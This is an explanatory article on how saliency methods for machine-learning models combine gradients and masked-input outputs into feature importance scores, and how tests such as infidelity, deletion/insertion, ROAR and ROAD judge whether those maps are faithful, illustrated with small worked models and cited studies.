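# How saliency methods combine gradients and masked-input responses into importance scores, and what this does to faithfulness

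## What does a saliency method add up or average?

A saliency method explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving an importance score to each feature of the input, such as each pixel, image region or word. Together the scores form a saliency map, which much of the literature calls a feature attribution. For example, a hospital might use a saliency method to check whether a disease classifier depends on a watermark on the X-ray (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, 2022).

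Most saliency methods collect many measurements of the model, then use an operation called the aggregation rule to combine them into one score per feature. Two methods can collect the same measurements and still return different maps if, for example, one averages them and the other takes their variance.

### Output, gradient, baseline and mask

A saliency map explains one number, the model output f(x). For an image classifier, this is usually the score of one class, such as "cow". For a captioning model, it can be the probability of the next word. Some methods for classifiers use the raw class score, or logit, as *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) does, and others use the probability that the classifier computes from all the scores. The two can behave differently because the probability of "cow" also rises when the score for "sheep" falls.

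The gradient of the output is a list of derivatives, one per feature. Each derivative is the rate at which the output changes when only that feature changes slightly. If brightening a pixel by 0.001 raises the "cow" score by 0.002, the derivative for that pixel is about 2. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) approximated the class score near the image by a linear function whose weights are these derivatives, and made a saliency map by taking the absolute value of each weight as the importance of its pixel.

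Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) give an example of a finished map in *RISE*. ResNet50, an image classifier, had labelled part of a photograph of sheep "cow". The high scores in the map for "cow" were on the one black sheep, and the authors suspected that the training data contained few black sheep.

A baseline is a reference input that represents the absence of a feature. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) suggests a black image for image models and a vector of zeros in place of the word embeddings (the words' numerical codes) for text models. Some methods average over many replacement values instead of using just one.

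A mask specifies which features keep their values and which take the baseline's. In an example from *Shapley Explanation Networks* (2021), the mask [0,1,0,1,1] combines the input x and the baseline r into [r1, x2, r3, x4, x5]. In text, masking a word can mean setting its count to zero. In images, the mask often covers whole patches, and its values may lie between 0 and 1, which dims a region instead of removing it.

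### Three steps

With these terms one can describe nearly every saliency method as three choices:

1. Choose points around the input. They may be the input itself, noisy copies of it, points on the line from the baseline to the input, or masked copies.
2. Measure something at each point, either the gradient or the output.
3. Combine the measurements into one score per feature.

There are versions of this scheme for both masking and gradient methods. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes masking methods by how they remove features, which model behaviour they analyse and how they summarise each feature's influence. Covert and colleagues fit 26 existing methods into this scheme, then mixed the choices to build and compare more than 60 new ones. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) describes gradient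 methods by a distribution of perturbed inputs, an "explainer" (usually the gradient) and a summary statistic, which is the mean of the gradients or of their squares.

SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients at the noisy copies. VarGrad also takes gradients at points near the input but computes their variance. RISE averages the model's outputs on randomly masked copies of the input, and Integrated Gradients averages gradients along the line from a baseline to the input.

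For many masking methods the third step is a plain weighted sum. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, write each score as a linear combination of the outputs on all possible masks:

φᵢ = Σ_S A(i,S) · f(x_S)

Here φᵢ is the score of feature i, S is a set of kept features, x_S is the input with only those features kept, and the coefficients A(i,S) define the method. Removing one feature and recording the drop in output corresponds to a coefficient of 1 on the full input, −1 on the input without feature i, and 0 on all other masked inputs. With d features there are 2^d masks, more than a million for d = 20, so practical methods sample them. The formula does not cover variances or means of squares, because they are not linear in the measurements.

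### Why one gradient or one removal is not enough

Computing a single gradient takes one backward pass through the network, while the versions of SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients in *AGOP as Explanation* (2026) take fifty. There are three reasons to do the extra computation.

One problem is saturation, where a feature can matter a great deal even though small changes to it have no effect. Sundararajan and colleagues give the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the output is 1 and would be 0 at the baseline x = 0. Removing the feature would reveal its effect here, but removing one feature at a time fails when either of two features is enough to produce the output. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, show a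 small network whose output reaches its maximum once its two inputs sum to 1. When both inputs are 1, the gradient is zero and setting either input to zero changes nothing, but setting both to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0. A film review with two equally damning words could produce the same pattern.

Noise is another reason. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) moved an image along a path so short that its two ends looked the same to a person. The classifier's label stayed correct all the way, but the derivatives for a single pixel swung widely. A small ripple in the output can cause this. For example, 0.01·sin(1000x) never contributes more than 0.01 to the output, but its derivative reaches 10 and can swamp the rest of the gradient. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that, in general, taking a gradient amplifies the rapidly varying parts of a function relative to the slowly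 varying ones.

Smilkov and colleagues concede that such noise may not be an error, since a speckled map may accurately describe a network that depends on scattered pixels. Their evidence for SmoothGrad was mostly that the averaged maps looked more coherent. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still applies SmoothGrad to make its heatmaps more visually appealing.

The remaining reason is interaction, the part of the output that appears only when several features are present together. Take f = x1·x2 at the input (1,1) with baseline (0,0). Removing either feature lowers the output by 1, so single removals count the interaction twice and add up to 2, although the output is only 1. Adding either feature alone to the baseline changes nothing, so single additions miss the interaction. Taking more points does not always solve this problem. *AGOP as Explanation* states that Integrated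 Gradients can fail on multiplicative interactions when the gradients of individual pixels are small.

### Additive, convex and damped rules

Three properties of aggregation rules bear on how well the resulting scores describe the model.

A rule is additive if its scores sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline x′:

Σᵢ φᵢ = f(x) − f(x′)

The right-hand side depends on the baseline, and so do the scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows that, for f = x1·x2 at (1,1), Integrated Gradients gives (1/2, 1/2) from the baseline (0,0) but (0, 1) from the baseline (1,0). Both pairs correctly sum to 1, but they measure the effects of different input changes, because x1 stays at 1 in the second case.

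A rule is convex if each score is a weighted average of that feature's measurements mᵢₖ, with weights that are non-negative and sum to one:

φᵢ = Σₖ wₖ · mᵢₖ, with wₖ ≥ 0 and Σₖ wₖ = 1

A convex score always lies within the range of the measurements it combines. SmoothGrad is convex, with weight 1/n on each of n gradients. The same formula can merge finished maps from different methods. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (Decker, Bhattarai et al., 2024) does this with weights optimised for each prediction. Whether a rule is convex depends on what counts as a measurement. An average of the drops in output after many removals is a convex combination of the drops but not of the outputs, because each drop is a difference of two outputs, with weights 1 and −1.

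A rule is damped if it multiplies some or all of the contributions cᵢₖ to a score by factors that pull them towards zero:

φᵢ = Σₖ sₖ · cᵢₖ, with 0 ≤ sₖ ≤ 1 and at least one sₖ < 1

"Damped" describes what papers in different fields call shrinkage, regularisation or low-pass filtering. LIME, a method that fits a linear model to the outputs on masked inputs, uses regularisation. As given in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), it minimises the squared error of the fit plus a penalty λ·R(v) on the coefficients v, which serve as the scores. With a single feature and a squared penalty, the fitted coefficient equals the unpenalised one times b/(b + λ), where b is the weighted mean square of the mask values, so a larger λ brings the score closer to zero.

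A method can have more than one of these properties. SmoothGrad is convex and damps the ripple from the earlier example. Averaging over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ multiplies the ripple's derivative by e^(−(1000σ)²/2), which is about 0.61 for σ = 0.001 and less than 0.00001 for σ = 0.005. The ripple shrinks because its positive and negative slopes cancel, not because any gradient loses weight relative to the others. Integrated Gradients on x1·x2 from the baseline (0,0) has all three properties. At (α, α), the derivative for each feature is α, and its plain average over the line is 1/2. The two scores sum to 1, as additivity requires, and each is half the derivative at the input.

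Additivity and damping can also conflict. Halving every score in an additive map makes the scores sum to only half the change in output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) derives a version of LIME's fit whose scores sum exactly to the change in output, with the penalty set to zero.

### Three meanings of "additive"

The literature uses "additive" for three different things, and Sarpong and Commey's survey contains all of them.

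The meaning adopted here, that scores sum to the change in output, also goes by the names completeness, efficiency, local accuracy and summation-to-delta.

Linearity in the model is a separate property, which means that the scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of their scores. Game theorists call this additivity too. The plain gradient is linear in the model, since the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, but the derivatives do not generally sum to the change in output. Conversely, absolute gradients rescaled to sum to f(x) − f(x′) are additive by construction but not linear in the model. Bilodeau and colleagues use a narrower version of linearity, which constrains the scores only for models without interactions.

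The third usage comes from Lundberg and Lee. For them an additive method is one whose scores are the coefficients of a simple surrogate model, a stand-in that predicts the output from the mask z alone:

g(z) = φ₀ + Σᵢ φᵢ · zᵢ

Here zᵢ is 1 if feature i is kept and 0 if not. LIME is additive in this sense by design, but its scores need not sum to the change in output, because its fitted linear model may not match the original model's output at the input being explained.

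### A model small enough to check by hand

The difference between these ideas shows up in a model with three features,

f = x1 + 3·x1·x2·x3

at the input (1,1,1) with baseline (0,0,0). Feature x1 contributes 1 by itself, and the three features together contribute a further 3. The table lists the output for all eight masks, next to the predictions from three candidate sets of scores.

| Features kept | Mask | Output | Scores (4, 3, 3) | Scores (2, 1, 1) | Scores (1, 0, 0) |
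|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 000 | 0 | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 100 | 1 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| x2 | 010 | 0 | −3 | 1 | 0 |
| x3 | 001 | 0 | −3 | 1 | 0 |
| x1, x2 | 110 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| x1, x3 | 101 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| x2, x3 | 011 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| all | 111 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The scores (4, 3, 3) are both the gradient at the input and the drops in output from removing one feature at a time. Predictions from these scores start at the full output of 4 and subtract the score of each removed feature. The scores (1, 0, 0) are both the gradient at the baseline and the gains in output from adding one feature at a time. The scores (2, 1, 1) give x1 its own contribution and split the interaction equally among the three features. Predictions from (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1) start at the baseline output of 0 and add the score of each kept feature.

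All three sets have the form (1 + 3s, 3s, 3s), where s, the fraction of the interaction credited to each feature, is 1, 1/3 or 0. Each set sums to 1 + 9s, so only the set with s = 1/3 is additive.

No set of three scores can reproduce the whole table. Matching the first four rows requires a starting value of 0 and the scores (1, 0, 0). These scores are right on seven of the eight masks, but they predict 1 for the full input, which is the input being explained, and the model returns 4. The additive set is right only on the baseline and the full input. The gradient at the input is right on the four masks that remove at most one feature. Which scores describe the model best depends on how much each row should count.

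## How can one tell whether a saliency map is faithful?

A saliency map is faithful if its scores accurately describe what the model does on the input, but nobody has a list of correct scores to check them against. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who knew which features mattered to the model would not need a map.

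Human judgement is not a reliable test of faithfulness, because a model may use different evidence than a person would. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a car on a road. If the classifier uses the road as evidence for "car", a faithful map marks the road, but a comparison with a hand-drawn box around the car would count this as an error. Most researchers therefore test a map against the model by changing the input, running the model again and comparing the new output with what the scores imply.

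### Predicting the change in output

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treat a map as a prediction of what happens when the input changes. Their measure, infidelity, is the mean squared error of that prediction:

INFD(φ) = E_I [ ( Σᵢ Iᵢ · φᵢ − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) )² ]

Here I is a perturbation drawn from a distribution that the tester chooses, and E_I is the average over that distribution. For each perturbation, the tester predicts the drop in output by multiplying each feature's score by the change in that feature and adding up the products. The tester then subtracts the observed drop and squares the difference. In the model f = x1 + 3·x1·x2·x3 at (1,1,1), removing a feature changes it by 1, so the predicted drop is the sum of the removed features' scores.

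The scores (4, 3, 3) equal the drops in output from removing each feature alone, so their infidelity for these removals is 0. The scores (2, 1, 1) are each 2 less than the corresponding drop, which gives an infidelity of 2² = 4. Removing all three features at once reverses the ranking. The output falls by 4, which equals the sum of (2, 1, 1), so their infidelity is 0. The scores (4, 3, 3) sum to 10, which is 6 more than the drop and gives an infidelity of 6² = 36.

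| Features removed | Scores (4, 3, 3) | Scores (2, 1, 1) | Scores (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| one at a time | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| two at a time | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| all three | 36 | 0 | 9 |

The interaction accounts for every value in the table. Removing any feature eliminates it and lowers the output by 3, no matter how many other features are removed. A map that assigns each feature a fraction s of the interaction predicts that this drop will be 3ks when k features are removed, so its infidelity is 9(ks − 1)². This is zero only at s = 1/k, so no single map can be best for every k.

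Yeh and colleagues prove general versions of this result. If the perturbation is a tiny change to one feature, the best scores approach the gradient. If it removes one feature at a time, the best score for each feature is the drop in output when that feature is removed. If it removes everything at once, any additive map is optimal. A particular weighting of all removals gives the Shapley value, which averages a feature's contribution over every order of adding the features. That weighting becomes infinite for the removal of all features, which forces the scores to be additive.

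Zero infidelity can be weak evidence of faithfulness when few perturbations are tested. The scores (0, 0, 4) also sum to 4, so they have zero infidelity if the only perturbation removes all three features at once, even though x3 contributes nothing without x1 and x2. In images, removing scattered pixels destroys little information if their neighbours remain, so Yeh and colleagues also remove whole squares.

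Faithfulness correlation, a measure by Bhatt, Weller and Moura, compares the same two quantities but asks only whether they rise and fall together. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, write it as

FC(φ) = Corr_S ( f(x) − f(x without S), Σ_{i∈S} φᵢ )

where S runs over random sets of a fixed number of features. In the small model, all three maps in the table get a perfect correlation of 1, whether the sets contain one feature or two. For sets of equal size, the predicted drops differ from the observed ones by a constant, and correlation ignores constants. It would also ignore a doubling of every score. A user who needs to know only which features matter more may accept this, but a user who wants the scores to state amounts cannot.

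### Removing features in order of score

The deletion and insertion tests, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced alongside RISE, discard even more of the map and keep only the ranking. In the deletion test, the tester removes features from the highest score to the lowest and records the output after each step. In the insertion test, the tester starts from an empty or blurred input and restores the features in the same order. The result is the area under the curve, which is approximately the average height of its points:

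Deletion(φ) = 1/(d+1) · Σₖ f(x without its k top-scored features), k = 0, …, d

Insertion(φ) = 1/(d+1) · Σₖ f(x with only its k top-scored features), k = 0, …, d

A good ranking gives a low deletion area, because the output drops early, and a high insertion area, because the output rises early. In the small model, the maps (4, 3, 3), (2, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0) all rank x1 first and x2 and x3 equal. Each produces the outputs 4, 0, 0, 0 in deletion and 0, 1, 1, 4 in insertion, so all three maps get the same scores on both tests.

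Deletion and insertion tests are biased even as tests of ranking. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) proves that ordering features by Shapley value gives the best possible area when the model is an increasing function of a sum of separate feature effects, as in logistic regression, but not always when features interact. Two redundant features are enough to make another order better. Suppose the output is 3·max(x1, x2) + 2·x3, with every feature equal to 1 and a baseline of 0. The Shapley values are 1.5, 1.5 and 2, so x3 comes first and the insertion curve is 0, 2, 5, 5. Inserting x1 first and then x3 gives 0, 3, 5, 5, which has a larger area.

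Hama and colleagues also calculate the average curve for a random ranking of the features. Without interactions, this curve is a straight line from the starting output to the final one, but interactions can move it off that line. In the small model, random insertion produces average outputs of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 4, and the middle two are far below the line. A tester should therefore compare a map with random rankings of the same features, not with the line.

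The results also depend on what replaces the removed pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues found that pixels restored to a plain canvas can form an oval that a classifier labels as a balloon, so they start insertion from a blurred image, which hides sharp edges. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. Hama and colleagues add that the two tests can disagree without either being wrong. Insertion into a blurred image may show that a classification depends on many pixels, while deletion that swaps in pixels from a slightly altered, misclassified image may show that changing a few is enough to change the classification.

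A map's shape also affects its scores. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), sharp maps do better in deletion, while spread-out maps do better in insertion because secondary regions help restore the output. The paper uses this to explain why RISE excels at insertion and its own method leads at deletion. It prefers deletion because that test starts close to the real image, while insertion starts far from it.

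Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which DeYoung and colleagues designed for text, replace the whole curve with one cut. The tester selects a set R of important words, usually those with the highest scores, and computes

COMP(R) = f(x) − f(x without R)

SUFF(R) = f(x) − f(x with only R)

High comprehensiveness means that the model needed the selected words, and low sufficiency means that those words are nearly enough by themselves, so a lower sufficiency score is better despite the name. With R = {x1} in the small model, comprehensiveness is 4, the largest possible, but sufficiency is a poor 3 because x1 alone gives an output of only 1. Adding x2 to R changes neither score. Every feature in an interaction looks necessary, but the selected set doesn't look sufficient until it includes all of them.

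### Retraining the model: ROAR

These tests all run the model on inputs with missing parts, which may not have appeared in its training data. Its output may therefore fall because the input is unfamiliar rather than because important features are missing. Hooker and colleagues measured this effect on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Their ResNet-50 classifier had an accuracy of 76.68% on intact images, but about 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch on images with the same damage reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed for classification was still there, but the original model could not use it.

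Their test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), takes this into account:

1. Compute a saliency map for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace the top-scored 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training images, five times to check for chance variation.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The faster accuracy falls as more pixels go, the better the map.

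A random ranking and a simple edge detector, neither of which uses the model, serve as controls. Several widely used gradient maps did no better than chance on this test.

Hooker and colleagues first checked ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They tried the worst possible ranking, with the 12 useless features at the top. As they removed features in that order, accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining it held until all 12 useless features were gone.

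However, the retrained model is not the one that produced the maps. Hooker and colleagues accept this limitation and argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. If accuracy doesn't drop, it is less certain that the original model ignored those pixels. Suppose a disease classifier relies entirely on a watermark, and a faithful map marks the watermark. Once the tester erases it from every X-ray, a new model may learn to diagnose from the lungs and do almost as well. ROAR would then give the map a low score, even though it correctly showed what the original model relied on. This can happen because ROAR measures how much the dataset's labels depend on the marked features, which can differ from how much a particular model depends on them.

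### What the shape of the mask gives away

Retraining creates another problem, because the new model can learn from where the pixels were removed. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical task in which a classifier must report whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map marks the object, and the tester blanks it out. The retrained model can then infer the answer from the position of the blank patch, so accuracy stays high and the good map fails the test.

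To see how much this matters in practice, Rong and colleagues trained a classifier on masks alone, with no pixel values, for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. With masks from a SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a classifier that saw the full images. Their analysis separates the information about the class C in an altered image x̃ into three terms, where M is the mask and I(·;·) is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another:

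I(x̃; C) = I(C; x̃ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x̃)

A tester wants to measure I(C; x̃ | M), the information that the remaining pixels carry about the class C once the mask M is known. But the masked image's total information about the class, I(C; x̃), also includes the mask's own information, I(C; M), minus I(C; M | x̃). The subtracted term could cancel the mask's contribution, but when every removed pixel has the same recognisable colour, anyone can recover the mask from the image. The subtracted term is then zero, and the mask's full contribution remains in the total.

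Their alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), hides the removal of pixels by replacing each missing one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones 1/12. Where neighbouring pixels are missing too, the averages form a system of linear equations that a computer can solve quickly.

Rong and colleagues ranked eight saliency methods twice, first by removing the most important pixels first and then by removing the least important first. When they filled in the removed pixels with a fixed colour and retrained the model, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.01, and one SmoothGrad variant came last in one and first in the other. With ROAD's replacement, the correlation rose to 0.61. Retraining also made little difference with ROAD. Rankings with and without it correlated at 0.84 and 0.94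 for the two removal orders, compared with 0.15 and 0.09 for the fixed colour. Testing one method took 33 seconds without retraining and 3,903 seconds with it.

Agreement between two removal orders shows that a test is consistent, but not that it is correct. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) makes this distinction with terms from psychological testing, where reliability is necessary for validity but not sufficient. *AIM* (Hsieh, Fang and Wei, 2026) applies the distinction to ROAD and warns that filling in removed pixels from their surroundings can leave class information in place, which may produce consistent rankings.

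Hsieh and colleagues propose replacing removed features with values from an adversarial copy of the input, which has small changes that push the model towards an error. They also test replacement methods with a random map, where removing features from the top or from the bottom should give the same result. Their method generally came closer to this ideal than blanking or interpolation. It also gave the most consistent rankings in 30 of 48 combinations of dataset, model and type of feature, across images, audio and recordings of brain activity.

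However, the best-scoring method depended on the choice of replacement. The adversarial version did not select the same best method as either alternative in any of the six domains. In all five audio and brain-signal domains, it ranked a plain gradient or a SmoothGrad variant first. The adversarial copy is made by following the model's gradients, so the test may be biased towards maps that are also made that way.

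Another remedy is to train a model on masked inputs from the start, so that inputs with missing words resemble its training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach.

### A test on breast scans

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen studied these choices in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), using 1,022 breast MRI samples labelled "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant", with 116 kept for testing. Their classifier was a transformer, which splits each image into patches and has attention weights that set how much each patch draws on the others. They compared seven saliency methods under four ways of removing a patch. Three changed the patch's brightness, and the fourth, attention masking, blocked it inside the network. The table gives deletion areas (lower is better) for a random ranking and three of the methods, all of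 which use gradients.

| Ranking | Black | Image minimum | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the best method beat the random ranking by only 0.009, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. With attention masking, the best methods beat it by 0.176. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that fixed brightness values produce such unnatural images that all maps look random. Their results support this for black patches, but the better methods still beat the random ranking when patches were white or set to each image's minimum value.

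Poolpol and colleagues also point out that comparing Grad-CAM with raw attention weights is uneven, because Grad-CAM explains one class at a time while a map of attention weights is the same for every class. When they averaged the Grad-CAM maps over all classes, Grad-CAM's deletion area under attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than the 0.407 of the final layer's attention weights. They suggest that part of Grad-CAM's advantage came from being given the class to explain. But the averaged version also used absolute gradients, whereas the original kept only positive contributions, so averaging may not account for the whole change. The study covers one task and one model with an accuracy of 57%, so the ranking of methods may not carry over to other models.

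### Why the tests disagree

A larger comparison shows how much the results depend on the choice of test. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) introduced LATEC, a benchmark of 17 saliency methods and 20 metrics, 11 of them for faithfulness. It covers two-dimensional images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds, with three datasets and three models for each. The 7,560 combinations produced 326,790 maps and 378,000 scores.

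Klein and colleagues tested whether faithfulness metrics agree on each saliency method's rank more closely than random ranks would. On images, the metrics did so in only 44% of cases on average, from 0% for occlusion, which covers one patch at a time, to 100% for Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network layer by layer, ranked first of 17 methods on sufficiency and 16th on ROAD. Integrated Gradients ranked first on deletion and 13th on sufficiency. A researcher who reports only one metric can therefore make the same method look excellent or poor. Klein and colleagues recommend using many metrics and reporting the spread of a method's ranks alongside its average rank.

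Shanklin and colleagues show that such reversals can occur without noise, unfamiliar inputs or a badly trained model. They construct a model with four features and an output of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They apply three standard criteria to three maps, using the two highest-scored features as the set R for sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

| Map | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
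|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different map scores best on each criterion, so any two criteria rank at least one pair of maps in opposite orders. Because all the numbers are exact, better measurement would not resolve these disagreements.

Shanklin and colleagues trace the disagreement to three choices that define a criterion: which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to assess the model's response to each one, and how to combine the assessments into a single number. A faithfulness test therefore has its own aggregation rule, just as a saliency method does. Infidelity averages squared errors, faithfulness correlation computes a correlation, and sufficiency uses a single comparison. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight criteria in this form. ROAR does not fit because it changes the model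 as well as the input.

They argue that the word "faithful" leaves these choices open and that they should be made according to how the explanation will be used. Their example is the notice in which American lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the refusal. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value assigns 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. If the record of credit use contained a mistake, the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it.

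Ranking reasons by the effect of removing each one alone would fix this case. But when either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, removing just one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would appear to matter.

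## How do masking methods turn many model outputs into one score per feature?

Masking methods need only the model's outputs, so they work without access to its weights or gradients. Covert and colleagues list the ways existing methods summarise those outputs. Some methods only select a subset of important features. The others score every feature by removing it, adding it, averaging the outputs when it is present, computing its Shapley value or fitting an additive model. The Banzhaf value, another rule from game theory, links several of these scoring approaches.

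Applied to f = x1 + 3·x1·x2·x3 at (1,1,1) with baseline (0,0,0), the rules give these scores:

| Rule | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one feature | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Include one feature | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Banzhaf value | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 3.25 |
| RISE, keeping each feature with probability 1/2 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 4.25 |

The output rises by 4 from the baseline to the input, and only the Shapley scores add up to 4, so only they are additive here. All five rules rank x1 first, but they differ in how much importance they give x2 and x3.

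### Removing or adding a single feature

Occlusion removes one feature, or one patch of an image, and records the drop in output:

φᵢ = f(x) − f(x without i)

Inclusion starts from the baseline x′ and records the gain from adding one feature:

φᵢ = f(x with only i) − f(x′)

For d features, occlusion and inclusion each take d + 1 runs of the model. Neither uses random sampling, so repeating either one gives the same map. But each measures a feature in only one context. Occlusion therefore overcounts the interaction in the example model and would miss two redundant features, while inclusion misses the interaction and would overcount the redundant features.

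Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *PAMI*, argue that occlusion often finds only the most distinctive part of an object, because the classifier can recognise the object from what remains. Their method, PAMI, masks most of the image and keeps one part at a time. In its sliding-window version, a pixel's score is the average output over the nᵢ windows that cover it:

φᵢ = (1/nᵢ) · Σ_w f(x with only window w), over windows w that cover i

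The windows were circles with a radius of 40 pixels, moved 6 pixels at a time. Another version keeps superpixels, patches of pixels grouped by appearance by a segmentation algorithm, and averages the maps from four such algorithms.

If each part is a single feature, PAMI gives (1, 0, 0) in the running model, the same as inclusion. If the parts are instead the windows {x1, x2} and {x2, x3}, which produce outputs of 1 and 0, the scores are (1, 0.5, 0). Feature x2 scores higher than x3 only because it shares a window with x1, although the model treats x2 and x3 identically. The interaction needs all three features, so neither window reveals it. PAMI therefore suits models that collect evidence from separate regions, which is what Shi and colleagues assume image classifiers do.

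On ImageNet, the superpixel version of PAMI had an insertion area of 0.5965, compared with 0.5741 for occlusion and 0.5460 for RISE. The sliding-window version scored 0.5566, lower than occlusion. These comparisons may favour PAMI, because the insertion test begins by restoring small parts of a blurred image, and the superpixel version runs the model on very similar images.

### Averaging over every context

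The Shapley and Banzhaf values consider a feature in all possible contexts. Both start from its marginal contributions, which are the gains in output from adding feature i to each set S of other features:

Δᵢ(S) = f(x_S with i added) − f(x_S)

The Banzhaf value is their plain average:

φᵢ = (1/2^(d−1)) · Σ_S Δᵢ(S)

The Shapley value gives each set a weight that depends on its size:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · Δᵢ(S)

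Both sums run over all sets S that exclude feature i. The Shapley weight is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i when all d features arrive in random order. In the running model, x2 adds 3 if it arrives last and nothing otherwise. It arrives last in two of the six possible orders, so its Shapley value is 1.

The table shows the gains from adding x1 and the weight that each rule gives them.

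| Features already present | Gain from x1 | Removal | Inclusion | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| x2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| x3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| x2, x3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Score of x1 | | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1.75 |

The weights in each column are non-negative and sum to one, so all four rules are weighted averages of marginal contributions. Removal and inclusion each put all the weight on one marginal contribution.

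Of the four rules, only the Shapley value is additive for every model. In any single order of arrival, the gains add up to the full change in output, because each step starts where the previous one ended. Averaging over orders preserves that sum. The other three are additive when the model has no interactions, but not in general. Lin and colleagues note that the Shapley value is the only rule linear in the outputs that is additive, keeps scores within the range of the gains, and gives equal scores to features with equal gains.

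How far the Banzhaf value departs from additivity depends on how many features interact. Suppose a product of k features contributes c to the output. Adding one of these features changes the output by c only when the other k − 1 are present, which is true of one in 2^(k−1) sets, so the product adds c/2^(k−1) to each feature's Banzhaf value. For two features these shares sum to c, so the Banzhaf value is additive for models with no interactions beyond pairs. For three features the sum is 0.75c, as in the running model, and for ten it is about 0.02c. An effect that needs ten image patches at once would therefore almost vanish from a Banzhaf map, while the Shapley value would split all of it equally among the ten patches.

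In return, the Banzhaf value of two merged features equals the sum of their separate Banzhaf values, a property the Shapley value lacks. In the running model, merging x2 and x3 gives a Banzhaf value of 1.5, which is 0.75 + 0.75. The merged feature's Shapley value is also 1.5, but the separate Shapley values sum to 2. This property matters for images, where the division into patches is arbitrary. Banzhaf maps still depend on the division, however, because the same merger raises the Banzhaf value of x1 from 1.75 to 2.5. Covert and colleagues prefer the Shapley value overall but accept that the choice between these two properties may depend on the use.

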